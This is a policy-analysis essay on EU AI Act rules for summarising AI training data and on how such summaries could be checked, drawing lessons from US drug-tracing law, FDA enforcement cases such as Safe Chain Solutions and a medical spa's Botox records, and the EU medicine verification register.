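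The rules may change again. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright* (2026) reports that in March the European Parliament urged new rules to protect creative works from AI training. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that in September the Commission opened a consultation that included the use of copyrighted content in AI. The consultation closed on 3 November.

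### What developers have published

For the first year, most large developers ignored the form. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that the documents for both models described the training data only very briefly, and that Mistral provided little more. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found four, all from smaller or open projects, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the form. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

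By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries. The lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, along with 46 models that the lab thinks still need one. All the large developers that had published nothing in January now have at least one summary. So do Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, although in early August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The prospect of fines seems to have been more effective than a year of legal duty without enforcement, at least in increasing the number of summaries.

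The lab grades each summary for transparency, roughly how clear and complete it is, and for usefulness, or how easily people can find, understand and act on it. These are some of its grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
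| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Phi-4's summary ranked last among those graded. Asked on the form whether it trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Google uses one document for a family of models, even where the models differ significantly. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, notes that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources. The lab also found that none of the summaries published by August mentioned the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

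The grades come from a checklist of 242 items, which Blankvoort and colleagues weighted by importance. One of them scored each summary and another checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the second person did not grade the summaries independently. They also counted optional items as mandatory, to reward developers that volunteer more, so a developer could get a C without breaking the law.

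More importantly, the raters could read only the documents. Although the checklist includes correctness, a developer that invented a list of sources could earn an A. The raters also skip the follow-up questions when a developer plausibly answers "no", so a developer that falsely denied crawling the web would lose no points for failing to list the sites. Apertus probably deserves its grade, but the raters couldn't confirm that its list is complete.

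### What the AI Office can check

The AI Office has much stronger powers than the raters. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also provides for fines if a company answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information.

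The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these included developers that had not published a summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

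The steps reported by early December do not include a fine. The AI Office also has to divide its attention between training data and more urgent problems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

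Under the European Commission's notice, the AI Office can verify whether a developer has filled in the summary form correctly, but it cannot carry out "checks whether specific content has been used or not". If the illustrator complains that a developer trained on her drawings and hid it, the AI Office won't search the training data for them. The Commission directs her to mediation or the courts instead.

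This still leaves some room for checking. The AI Office could ask a developer for its crawler's totals by domain and compare them with the published list, without looking for any particular work. It could also compare the summary with the technical documentation. Neither comparison would take much effort, since the developer already needs the totals to compile the list. The comparisons would expose carelessness and some crude lies. But the totals, the documentation and the summary all come from the same company, so a developer that left a dataset out of all three would pass both checks.

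Testing the model directly would not close this gap. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. The AI Office could then look for signs that the model had memorised particular texts, but this would resemble the checks the notice rules out.

If a dataset is missing from the summary, the engineers who loaded it are the people most likely to know. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. An engineer could tell the AI Office which dataset is missing and where the company keeps it, and the office could then demand the records for that dataset by name.

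## The American drug tracing law and its enforcement

Congress enacted the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in November 2013 to protect patients from counterfeit, stolen and contaminated drugs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, enforces it. Prescription drugs in the United States pass through several companies, and the Act requires each one to keep its own record of what it bought or sold. An inspector who doubts a pharmacy's records can ask the supplier for its record of the same sale, whereas an AI developer's training records all come from one company.

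### One box from factory to pharmacy

Before selling a box of tablets, the manufacturer must put a product identifier on it. The U.S. Code's *Title 21* defines this as a code, readable by both people and scanners, that contains the drug's national code number, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the lot number and the expiry date. A lot is a production batch, so many boxes share a lot number, but each has its own serial number.

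The manufacturer sells the box to a wholesaler and sends two documents with it. The first, the transaction information, gives the drug's name, strength and lot number, the number of containers, the date, and the names and addresses of seller and buyer. Under the rules for electronic tracing, it must also include the product identifier of every package. The second document is the transaction statement. When the wholesaler sells the box on to a pharmacy, it issues both documents afresh, and in its transaction statement it asserts that:

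1. it is authorised to trade
2. it received the product from an authorised firm
3. it received transaction information and a transaction statement from the previous owner
4. it did not knowingly ship a suspect or illegitimate product
5. it had systems in place to verify products
6. it did not knowingly provide false transaction information
7. it did not knowingly alter the transaction history

The transaction statement works as an attestation because an identifiable firm is answerable for it. The Act accepts it on paper or in electronic form and does not mention a signature. But three of the seven assertions cover only what the seller knows, and the third assertion on the list would be true even if the previous owner's documents were forged. A licensed wholesaler that buys convincing counterfeit tablets from another licensed wholesaler, which was also deceived, can truthfully make all seven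 assertions about them.

The pharmacy must not accept the box without both documents, and everyone in the chain may deal only with authorised partners. To be authorised, a manufacturer needs a valid FDA registration, a pharmacy needs a state licence, and a wholesaler needs a state licence and must report its licences to FDA every year. Tracing ends at the pharmacy because the Act does not count dispensing to a patient as a transaction.

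Suppose the pharmacist notices smeared print on the box and suspects a counterfeit. *Title 21* of the U.S. Code requires her to set the product aside and investigate with her trading partners. She must check the lot number and the identifiers of at least three packages or 10 percent of them, whichever is more, so 20 in a delivery of 200. The manufacturer has 24 hours to tell her whether it assigned an identifier. A match shows that the number is genuine, but a counterfeiter can copy it onto a fake box. If she concludes, in coordination with the manufacturer, that the product is illegitimate, she must keep a sample for testing and, within 24 hours, notify FDA and any immediate trading partners that may have received the product.

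Each firm keeps its own records for six years, whereas Europe has a shared register of serial numbers. Until November 2023, the Act also required sellers to pass on a transaction history with the product, listing every earlier sale back to the manufacturer. Congress had scheduled this duty to end on the day electronic tracing began. FDA now has to reconstruct a box's path by asking the firms along it for their records. Wholesalers have 24 hours to answer and pharmacies two business days. This arrangement helps keep each firm's customers and suppliers confidential, but if even one firm has lost its records or never kept any, FDA may be unable to reconstruct the full path.

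### Ten years' notice and four years of delay

Congress phased the Act in slowly. Firms had to start exchanging transaction documents in 2015, often on paper. Manufacturers had until November 2017 to start putting identifiers on packages, and pharmacies could trade unidentified packages until November 2020. The last step was to trace each package electronically through systems that could exchange data with one another. That requirement took effect on 27 November 2023, ten years after enactment, but FDA has postponed it repeatedly:

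| Type of firm | Date in the Act | End of FDA's exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 November 2023 | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 November 2023 | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies and other dispensers | 27 November 2023 | 27 November 2025 |
| Small dispensers | 27 November 2023 | 27 November 2027 |

In August 2023, three months before the deadline, FDA announced a one-year "stabilization period" during which it did not intend to enforce the new requirements. Near the end of that period, it granted the staggered exemptions of 2025, which covered only firms that had set up data connections with their trading partners or could document that they had tried.

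FDA gave its reasons in *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1)* (2024). Many firms had connected their systems, but the data they exchanged was sometimes missing or wrong. The firms said they couldn't correct the errors without significantly delaying deliveries, including those of drugs already in shortage. If the electronic record for a genuine box of chemotherapy has the wrong serial number, a pharmacist who follows the law strictly has to hold the box while a patient waits. FDA decided that patients' access to medicines mattered more than meeting the deadline.

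Small dispensers had a different problem, which was the time, cost and resources needed to build the systems. FDA described these difficulties in *DSCSA Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582 of the FD&C Act* (2024) and exempted the dispensers until November 2026. On 6 August 2026 it added another year, according to *A Refill on Relief* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. FDA explains in *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* that this time it needed to finish studying whether small dispensers can do electronic tracing at all. Congress had set a deadline of May 2022 for that study, eight and a half years after enactment, but FDA opened its survey more than four years after the deadline. More than 500 small dispensers responded, the pharmacists' association NCPA reports in *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026).

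A dispenser is small if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. A small dispenser doesn't have to tell FDA that it is using the exemption. It must still buy only from authorised partners, investigate suspect products, and keep transaction records or have access to them.

The delays are a warning for anyone designing a similar system for training data. Drug companies had ten years to prepare and were recording sealed boxes with printed numbers, but they still struggled to make their records agree. Datasets are harder to count because developers filter, merge and split them before training.

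### Four warning letters

A warning letter is FDA's formal notice that it has found significant violations. It imposes no fine, but FDA can follow it with a seizure of goods or a court injunction. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, counts three such letters to wholesalers under the Act:

- McKesson, in 2019, for distributing illegitimate drugs to pharmacies
- Safe Chain Solutions, in 2023, for distributing counterfeits, a case that also led to a criminal prosecution
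- Sterling Distributors, in June 2025, for violations that included trading without a licence

The first letter to a dispenser went to a Texas clinic, Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, on 1 April 2026. The legal and trade press seems to have reported no further letters under the Act by early December. FDA also has milder measures. ECA Academy's *GDP in the US* describes one, an "untitled letter" that FDA sent in December 2022 to the testing laboratory Valisure, whose former subsidiary, a pharmacy and wholesaler, had failed to investigate suspect products.

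FDA has sent only four warning letters in thirteen years, partly because of the delays. It could hardly punish firms for missing electronic data while it was exempting them from exchanging it. The two most recent letters concern older duties that the exemptions never covered.

### More Botox used than bought

Pure Indulgence is a medical spa, a clinic that offers cosmetic treatments under a doctor's supervision. It offers Botox, which contains a nerve toxin and carries FDA's strongest warning because it can cause muscle weakness severe enough to stop a patient from breathing. FDA inspected the clinic in December 2025 and reported its findings in *Pure Indulgence Aesthetics* (2026).

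The inspectors compared purchase records from the clinic and from AbbVie, which makes Botox. Both sets covered 18 December 2024 to 1 December 2025, and they matched completely. The inspectors then used the clinic's treatment records to estimate how many units of "Botox" its staff had given patients between 1 January and 1 December 2025. The estimate was far higher than the number of units the clinic had bought.

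FDA blacked out the quantities in the published letter, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the clinic bought 20 vials of 100 units each and recorded injecting 5,000 units. The purchases account for 2,000 units, so the other 3,000, or 30 vials' worth, must have come from somewhere else.

This is reconciliation, which means checking one party's records against records that another party kept independently. The Act's tracing documents make it possible to compare the buyer's records with the seller's, but that comparison turned up nothing wrong. A purchase from an unlisted supplier doesn't appear in AbbVie's records, and the clinic could leave it out of its own. The hash tree likewise couldn't reveal the fifth document. FDA could find the gap at Pure Indulgence because the treatment records gave a total that the purchases had to cover.

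FDA concluded that the clinic had bought from unauthorised sources, but the gap alone doesn't prove this. The clinic might have used old stock, although the purchase records start two weeks before the treatment records, which allows for a little of that. It might also have bought genuine Botox from another authorised seller, or charged patients for more units than it injected. But the clinic offered no explanation, and FDA had other evidence. The manager's account of how much Botox she ordered and used fitted the treatment records, not the purchase records. The only order of the size she described was dated 2 December 2025, when the inspectors were already in the building. In the clinic's rubbish, they found an unlabelled vial with a ring of white powder in it. A laboratory identified the powder as the same type of toxin as in Botox, but the vial was a different shape from AbbVie's. The manager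 said she did not recognise the vial.

AbbVie had no motive to cover for the clinic, since it loses a sale whenever someone injects a substitute. The clinic needed treatment records to look after its patients, and it would have had to falsify many of them to hide the gap between its records and AbbVie's. Both sets of records could be converted into units of Botox, and each unit could be injected only once. FDA also had the authority to enter the clinic and read its charts. In *U.S. FDA Issues First Drug Supply Chain Security Act Warning Letter*, the law firm Sidley notes the value of the manufacturer's independent evidence and advises clinics to assume that FDA will use the method again.

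FDA built its first case against a dispenser on purchase records, patient charts and a vial in a bin, and didn't need the Act's tracing system. Licensed practitioners who administer drugs, and licensed staff working under them, are exempt from the duties to trace and verify products. That may be why FDA cited the clinic only for failing to show that it had bought from authorised partners and for handling a product without an identifier.

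Five days after the inspection ended, the clinic told FDA that it had reviewed its records and found no harm to patients, and that it had put a "drug custodian" in charge of ordering. It did not name the custodian, supply the records it had reviewed or explain the missing purchases. FDA found the reply inadequate because the agency could not verify any of it. California's training data law requires no more than this kind of assurance from developers.

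A regulator could use part of FDA's method on training data. A publisher that licenses books to AI developers has its own sales records, which the regulator could check to catch a developer that claimed a licence it had never bought. But copying a file doesn't use it up, so a developer that trains on a pirated library leaves no shortage to find. The nearest equivalent to the clinic's treatment total is the amount of data a training run processed, which a regulator might estimate from the computing power used. If a developer declared 10 trillion tokens and the run processed 15 trillion, the regulator could ask about the other 5 trillion. The developer might answer that it had used some of the data twice, which is common and would be hard to disprove from the total alone. A single undeclared book would also be far too small to detect this way.

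### Whether trading partners can do the policing

Critics can point out that violations seem common when inspectors look for them. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *New York Department of State warned consumers after citing 87 of 223* (2026) reports that state inspectors cited 87 of 223 medical spas for possible violations of state law. They found suspected counterfeits, but also expired drugs, dirty rooms and unlicensed staff, so the citation rate of almost 40 percent is a poor measure of how many clinics use fake drugs. Still, the findings make it unlikely that Pure Indulgence is the only clinic in the country with a sourcing problem.

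The other view is that the Act works mainly through the firms themselves. A wholesaler that can't produce a licence or transaction documents should find no customers, so FDA never needs to write to it. FDA would send few letters if this worked well, but also if nobody were checking, so the count alone can't show which is happening.

The Sterling case gives some evidence for both views. According to FDA's *Sterling Distributors* (2025), Sterling was selling prescription drugs from Florida without a Florida licence. On 4 December 2024, a pharmacy told Sterling that a patient had returned a drug that looked "mispackaged". The manufacturer later identified it from photographs as a counterfeit, a different product with a falsified label. The manufacturer contacted Sterling three times, and the pharmacy boards of Arkansas and Mississippi were already asking for Sterling's records or soon would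 be. The patient, the pharmacy, the manufacturer and the two state boards had all done something useful before FDA's inspectors arrived in March 2025.

They did not stop Sterling, however. It sent the counterfeit back to its supplier without investigating and kept selling drugs from the same lot until 3 February 2025, two months after the pharmacy's complaint. When FDA asked for its transaction records, Sterling replied that it "does not maintain such records in the ordinary course". So its customers had probably been accepting drugs without the documents the Act requires, from a wholesaler whose licence they could have checked.

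Trading partners can police a sale if at least one side wants the genuine product. A pharmacy that has unknowingly bought a counterfeit has good reason to complain, and the manufacturer has good reason to help. But if a clinic knowingly buys cheap toxin from an unlicensed seller, both profit and neither will report it. The patient can't tell what is in the syringe, and the manufacturer doesn't know about the sale, so an outsider has to compare the records. The small number of letters is therefore more worrying in the case of clinics than of wholesalers. To find out how much illicit product gets through, FDA could test drugs from a random sample of both.

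## Safe Chain Solutions: false histories for real medicine bottles

Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland, received one of FDA's four warning letters. It held licences in many states and sent many of its customers tracing documents in the required form. Between April 2020 and September 2021, its owners bought more than 28,000 bottles of HIV medicine from black-market suppliers for over $92.8 million and resold them to pharmacies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, in *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*. In its sentencing memorandum, the United States (2026) counts 28,000 bottles made by Gilead Sciences alone, so the total was probably higher.

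Many of the bottles were real ones that pharmacies had dispensed to HIV patients, who then sold them for cash. One supplier, Peter Khaim of Boulevard 9229, testified that he bought bottles on the street, removed the pharmacies' labels and posted the bottles to Safe Chain in cardboard boxes, some of which he had found in the rubbish. Safe Chain bought the bottles at 20 to 30 percent below the list price and resold them at 5 to 10 percent below it. Insurers then paid for medicine that an insurer had already paid for.

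Some bottles contained the wrong pills, which pharmacies reported at least a dozen times, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, in *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*. One patient, Gustavo Borja, lost consciousness for 24 hours after taking Seroquel, an antipsychotic, that he thought was his HIV medicine. Patients who got the right drug had no way of knowing whether it had expired or been left in a hot car. The number of people harmed is unknown, and patients whose pills had only weakened would have had little reason to suspect the bottle.

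### Warnings from pharmacies and staff

Complaints about opened and dirty bottles began in May 2020. The *Boyd and Brosius Indictment* (2024) quotes a text message that Charles Boyd, the chief executive, sent his brother and co-owner Patrick on 14 August: "Patient opened a bottle and it was different medication." The bottle came from a supplier called Gentek. Four days after the text, Safe Chain paid Gentek about $1.2 million for more drugs.

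The company's compliance director, Abigail Divilio, tried to verify the suppliers' documents. By 30 September 2020, she had confirmed that Boulevard's were false. On 12 October, she told the Boyds that a manufacturer believed one of the drugs was counterfeit and that Safe Chain should report it to FDA. Safe Chain paid Boulevard about $200,000 more on 23 October. Divilio testified that the owners ignored her repeated warnings, and another compliance manager testified that they told her not to put concerns in writing.

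The owners, who wanted the drugs approved, also used her checks to improve the forgeries. When a supplier called Synergy sent a history for its drugs, the compliance staff rightly contacted the distributor named in it, which said the document was false. Synergy sent a second version, and the staff objected to that too. The United States argues that Patrick Boyd then worked with Synergy on a third. Safe Chain went on to buy more than $6.7 million of Synergy's drugs.

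Safe Chain failed to report many of the incidents to FDA and reported others very late. It had known since 14 October 2020 that a patient had found the wrong drug in one lot, but it did not notify the agency about that lot until March 2021. The Act requires firms to notify FDA within 24 hours of determining that a product is illegitimate.

Patients and pharmacists had meanwhile complained to Gilead directly. In October 2020, Gilead told Safe Chain that the history for one lot contradicted Gilead's sales records. When Gilead alerted pharmacies in March 2021, Safe Chain assured its customers that its products "have proper T3 documentation tracing the products back to the manufacturer". T3 is the trade's name for the three tracing documents. Gilead sued in July 2021 and that month obtained an injunction barring Safe Chain from selling Gilead products.

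### The warning letter, the trial and the appeal

FDA inspected Safe Chain in April and May 2022, nine months after Gilead sued, and issued a warning letter in June 2023. The letter, *Safe Chain Solutions, LLC MARCS-CMS 636044* (2023), records that neither Gentek nor Boulevard had ever reported a licence to the agency, and that Boulevard had given Safe Chain a fraudulent licence. Safe Chain's own written procedure included a link to the public database where anyone can look up wholesalers' reported licences.

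In June 2022, soon after the inspection, Safe Chain told FDA that it had never knowingly bought illegitimate products and believed the problem had arisen at the pharmacies. In its warning letter, FDA judged this reply inadequate because the company had given no documents to support its belief about the pharmacies. Safe Chain settled with Gilead in February 2024, and Law360's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Safe Chain Solutions, LLC et al* reports that the deal barred Safe Chain from buying certain Gilead products. In March 2025, Harper-Velazquez (2025) closed FDA's case in *Safe Chain Solutions, LLC MARCS-CMS 636044*, writing that the company appeared to have addressed the violations. FDA was judging whether the company had since corrected its procedures, not whether its owners had lied.

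A grand jury indicted the three owners in June 2024. One of them, Adam Brosius, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and received 97 months in prison. In October 2025, a jury convicted the other two, Patrick and Charles Boyd, of wire fraud, introducing misbranded drugs, and conspiring to traffic in medical products with false documentation, among other charges. In March 2026, the judge sentenced Patrick Boyd to 18 years and Charles Boyd to 20. The Partnership for Safe Medicines, in *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd*, lists the case as under appeal, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

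The partnership, which campaigns against counterfeit medicines, argues in *Counterfeit drug crimes typically earn light sentences* (2026) that all this took too long and that FDA should have stepped in soon after Gilead's first raid on the warehouse. That seems right, given how much evidence Gilead already had. But the charges cover nothing after September 2021, so we can't tell from them whether the delay harmed more patients.

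### Eight bottles and their paperwork

Gilead's evidence included eight bottles that pharmacies had bought from Safe Chain and that turned out to contain the wrong pills. Sunkara (2021), in *Declaration of Susmitha Sunkara*, describes how Gilead's quality department investigated them. Most of the bottles themselves looked authentic, but on several a laboratory found traces of a second seal over the original one. Each bottle had a transaction history, and all eight histories contradicted Gilead's records:

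| Claim in the history | Gilead's records | Bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Gilead sold the lot to Drogueria Betances, an authorised distributor | Gilead sold Betances nothing from that lot | 3 |
| Gilead sold the bottle on a certain date | Gilead had not yet made or released the lot, or had already sold all of it | 3 |
| Gilead sold the bottle to a certain firm | Gilead never sold the medicine to that firm | 2 |

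Gilead was suing Safe Chain, so it had an interest in the result. But ViiV, another maker of HIV drugs, found the same thing. Its representative, Nicole Wolfe, testified that she had compared 87 pages of histories with ViiV's sales records and found no matches. Checking the histories this way was slow, and the false ones from Boulevard alone filled more than 2,000 pages.

Safe Chain sold Elm Drugs, a New York pharmacy, a bottle whose history listed three sales: from Gilead to Gentek, from Gentek to Safe Chain, and from Safe Chain to Elm Drugs. The last two presumably took place as described. The first was invented, and it was the one that brought the bottle into the legal supply chain. Below the sales, Safe Chain had printed the transaction statement, with all seven assertions that the Act requires. Elm Drugs could have resold the bottle and truthfully added a fourth sale to the history.

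Good records kept further down the chain can't correct a false first entry, so an honest firm can only check with the party named there. Elm Drugs could have asked Gilead whether Gentek was a customer, and Gilead, which had only sixteen authorised distributors for these medicines, would have said no. Some pharmacies may not have wanted to ask. Safe Chain also sold bottles without any history, and a salesman testified that Patrick Boyd let him offer different prices depending on whether a bottle had one.

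*Gilead wins ruling in battle against alleged counterfeiters in HIV drug case* (Buntz, 2023) reports a federal judge's finding in Gilead's civil case that genuine medicines with a falsified history are counterfeit. The ruling makes sense for medicines because patients can't see how the pills were stored and have to rely on the recorded history.

### What serial numbers would have changed

During the fraud, the tracing documents identified medicines by lot, and the law did not yet require electronic tracing of each package. One history in Gilead's evidence covered 156 bottles from more than 30 lots.

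Gilead refuted all eight histories with lot numbers, dates and its list of customers, and did not need serial numbers. Serial numbers would matter against a more careful forger. Suppose Gilead sold 1,000 bottles of a lot to a distributor in August, and a forger falsely claims that 20 bottles bought on the street came from that delivery. The lot and the date would both match Gilead's records. If the history also has to give each bottle's serial number, the distributor can look up the 20 numbers and see that it sold those bottles to someone else, or never had them.

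Gilead Sciences' *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2026) alleges that Pain Relief Rx, a pharmacy in Queens, sold a used bottle of the HIV drug Biktarvy on an online marketplace for pharmacies in December 2025. A pharmacist working with Gilead bought it for $1,999, about 53 percent below the list price. Gilead looked up the serial number and found that it had sold the bottle to the wholesaler McKesson. McKesson had sold it to a pharmacy in Philadelphia, which confirmed dispensing it to a patient in October. These are allegations, but the trail is specific and the firms along it had no obvious reason to invent it.

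Using the serial number, Gilead got an answer within a few enquiries, but only after somebody had become suspicious and bought the bottle. By then, FDA's exemptions had ended for everyone except small dispensers. Gilead alleges that the marketplace sellers had been doing this for years, and that one family's pharmacies sold more than $26 million of its HIV medicines on a single marketplace between 2022 and 2024.

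A routine check of the serial number would probably have raised no alarm. The manufacturer confirms only that it assigned the number, which is true of a genuine bottle even if someone has refilled it with Seroquel. Tracing ends at the pharmacy, so no shared record shows that a patient has already received the bottle.

The move to electronic tracing also ended the duty to pass on the transaction history. In 2020, a pharmacist could read the whole claimed history and phone the distributor at the top of it, but now she may see only the firm that sold her the bottle. If an investigator traced a bottle like those from Safe Chain, the trail from Gilead would end at the pharmacy that first dispensed it, while the trail back from the last pharmacy would end at Gentek or Boulevard. That gap is strong evidence of fraud, and serial numbers make the fraud much easier to prove. But Safe Chain's owners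 already had proof of fraud in September 2020 and continued to buy the bottles.

### Real novels with a forged licence

The first entry in a training dataset's history can be false too. A data broker could copy 50,000 novels from a pirate site and sell them to an AI developer with a signed statement that the publishers licensed them. As with the pirated novel in the hash tree, the hashes would match and the signature would be valid, but neither would show that the statement was false. A developer could also download the pirated novels itself and sign a statement that it had bought them.

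The signature becomes useful once the fraud is discovered, because the signer can then be held responsible. The Boyds went to prison partly because of false paperwork, but the convictions came five years after patients started finding the wrong pills.

Safe Chain's histories were easy to refute because they named outsiders, such as Drogueria Betances, who could deny them. A developer that writes "data from third-party partners" names nobody who could deny the claim, and the EU's form does not ask for the names of rights holders who licensed their work. A regulator could demand the list of licences in confidence and contact a random sample of the publishers on it. If a tenth of the licences were forged, asking 30 publishers would expose at least one forgery about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), provided the publishers kept good records and answered honestly. This would cost very little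 compared with training a large model.

The method works less well for data than for medicines. A bottle can be in only one place, so Gilead could trace it to Philadelphia and show that its reappearance in Queens made no sense. But a publisher can license the same novel to ten developers, and a pirated copy may be identical to a licensed one, with no smeared label or second seal to distinguish it. Much of the data also has no equivalent of Gilead to keep sales records. For a forum post, the only record of how it entered the collection may be the log of the developer's own crawler.

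Safe Chain was exposed because patients noticed the wrong pills and one of them collapsed. Users of an AI model would get no such warning, because a model trained on pirated novels writes just as well as one trained on licensed copies. The novelists would have a reason to complain, but they can't see the training data.

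## The European medicine verification system and its false alerts

The European Union has a shared register that could have exposed Safe Chain's resold bottles. Pharmacists check the code on each pack of prescription medicine against the register, and cancel the code when they hand over the pack. If the same pack turns up at another pharmacy, scanning it should raise an alert.

### Asking a register instead of the seller

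*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets out the procedure, which has applied since February 2019. The manufacturer seals each pack so that tampering shows, and prints a square barcode on it. The barcode holds much the same data as the American identifier, but its serial number must be random, so that a forger has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. Before the pack goes on sale, the company licensed to market it must make sure the code is in the register of every country where it will sell the pack. A central hub links the national registers, so a pharmacy in Lisbon can check a pack made for Spain.

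When the pharmacist scans a pack, the software searches for an active code with the same product code and serial number. It must respond within 300 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases. If it finds a match, she cancels the code and hands over the medicine. If the code is missing or already cancelled, she gets an alert, and if the pack may be fake she must keep it and tell the authorities. She can undo a cancellation only within ten days, at the same premises, and only if the pack has not gone to a patient.

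An American pharmacist relies mainly on documents from the seller. A European pharmacist checks a pack against data that manufacturers entered in a register, and a dishonest wholesaler can't change that data by forging paperwork. But the register records scans rather than sales, so it doesn't show which firms owned the pack before it reached the pharmacy.

| Question about a pack | United States | European Union |
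|---|---|---|
| Did the manufacturer issue this code? | The manufacturer has 24 hours to answer | The register answers in under a second |
| Has a pharmacy already dispensed it? | No shared record | Yes, if that pharmacy cancelled the code |
| Who owned it before? | Each firm has its own records | The register doesn't record sales |
| Who keeps the records? | Every trading partner | Non-profit bodies that manufacturers set up and pay for |

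The European design would flag a pack when a second pharmacy dispensed it, provided the first had cancelled the code. If the first pharmacy didn't cancel it, the code stays active and the resold pack passes. A forger can also copy the code of a genuine pack that is still on a shelf. The pack that a pharmacist scans first will pass, so the genuine one may trigger the alert.

In October 2023, the system encountered actual counterfeits. The European Medicines Agency's *EMA alerts EU patients and healthcare professionals to reports of falsified Ozempic* describes counterfeit pens of the diabetes medicine at wholesalers in the EU and the UK, in packs with serial numbers copied from genuine ones. The numbers showed up as inactive when scanned. The agency had no evidence that any legal pharmacy had dispensed the pens. EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* reports that a laboratory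 found insulin in suspected pens instead of the drug on the label. Insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who doesn't need it, so a single true alert can prevent serious harm.

### The first years in figures

The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024), an evaluation of the system's first five years, reports 11 confirmed falsifications since 2019. The figure covers only medicines that the EU authorises centrally. Member states handle the rest, and the Commission could not total their cases because their definitions of suspected and confirmed cases differ too much. The 11 also cannot be compared with earlier years, because the Commission's only earlier figure is a count of 30 *potential* cases between 2011 and 2016.

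In September 2023, pharmacies and other dispensers broke EU law by failing to cancel the codes on 26 percent of the packs they handed out. By December 2025, they were cancelling 90 percent, according to Queirós in *EMVO and EMVS Update*. EMVO is the European Medicines Verification Organisation, the non-profit that runs the central hub. Its general manager, Mjaanes (2025), gives the total as 10 billion packs a year in *European Medicines Verification Organisation*. If both figures cover the same packs, about a billion packs a year still reach patients with codes that would pass another scan.

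*FMD alerts in 2020* (Courtney, 2020) reports that about 6 percent of all scans raised an alert in the system's early days, and about 1 percent a year later. Some alerts occurred because manufacturers had not uploaded their codes, and others because pharmacy scanners changed capital letters to lowercase or misread dates. A single missing upload can set off an alert for every pack in a batch.

EMVO's members responded by asking that pharmacies be allowed to go on dispensing packs that raised false alerts until the rate fell below 0.05 percent, warning that up to 2,000 products might otherwise run short (Brennan, 2019, *40% of Manufacturers Fail to Connect to EU Medicines Verification System*). FDA faced the same choice over missing electronic records, and European authorities mostly made it the same way. They allowed "stabilisation periods", in which a pharmacist could dispense a pack despite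 an alert after checking the packaging carefully, and extended them several times. In March 2024, five years after the launch, six member states still let pharmacies do this.

The alert rate had fallen to 0.08 percent by December 2025, less than half the January 2023 rate, according to Queirós. Cancellations rose over the same three years, so it is unlikely that alerts fell only because pharmacists stopped scanning. EMVO changed how it calculates the rate in 2021, according to TraceLink's *European Union Regulatory Updates*, so the earliest rates are not strictly comparable with the latest.

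Italy joined the system in 2026, a year after Greece. Europa Press' *El SEVeM destaca su papel en la seguridad de los medicamentos* (2026) reports that Spain's alert rate is below the 0.05 percent limit and that the country is doing better than France or Germany. The Finnish operator Fimvo (2026) announced a record-low rate for 2025. Both claims come from national operators describing their own work.

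### Eleven million alerts a year

Queirós also counts about 14 billion transactions a year but does not define the alert rate. The rate is most likely a share of transactions, because Courtney gives it as a share of scans and Europa Press describes the EU limit as a share of transactions. In that case, 0.08 percent of 14 billion is about 11 million alerts a year. If the rate were a share of packs instead, there would be 8 million, which makes little difference to what follows.

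How many of these alerts are true depends on how common fakes are:

```
true share of alerts = (share of packs that are fake
                        × share of fakes that raise an alert)
                        ÷ alert rate
```

EMVO's *Medicines Verification System Goes Live Across EU* repeats an older Commission estimate that about 0.005 percent of medicines in the legal supply chain were counterfeit. If this is still right and every counterfeit raises an alert, then at an alert rate of 0.08 percent, 15 of every 16 alerts are false.

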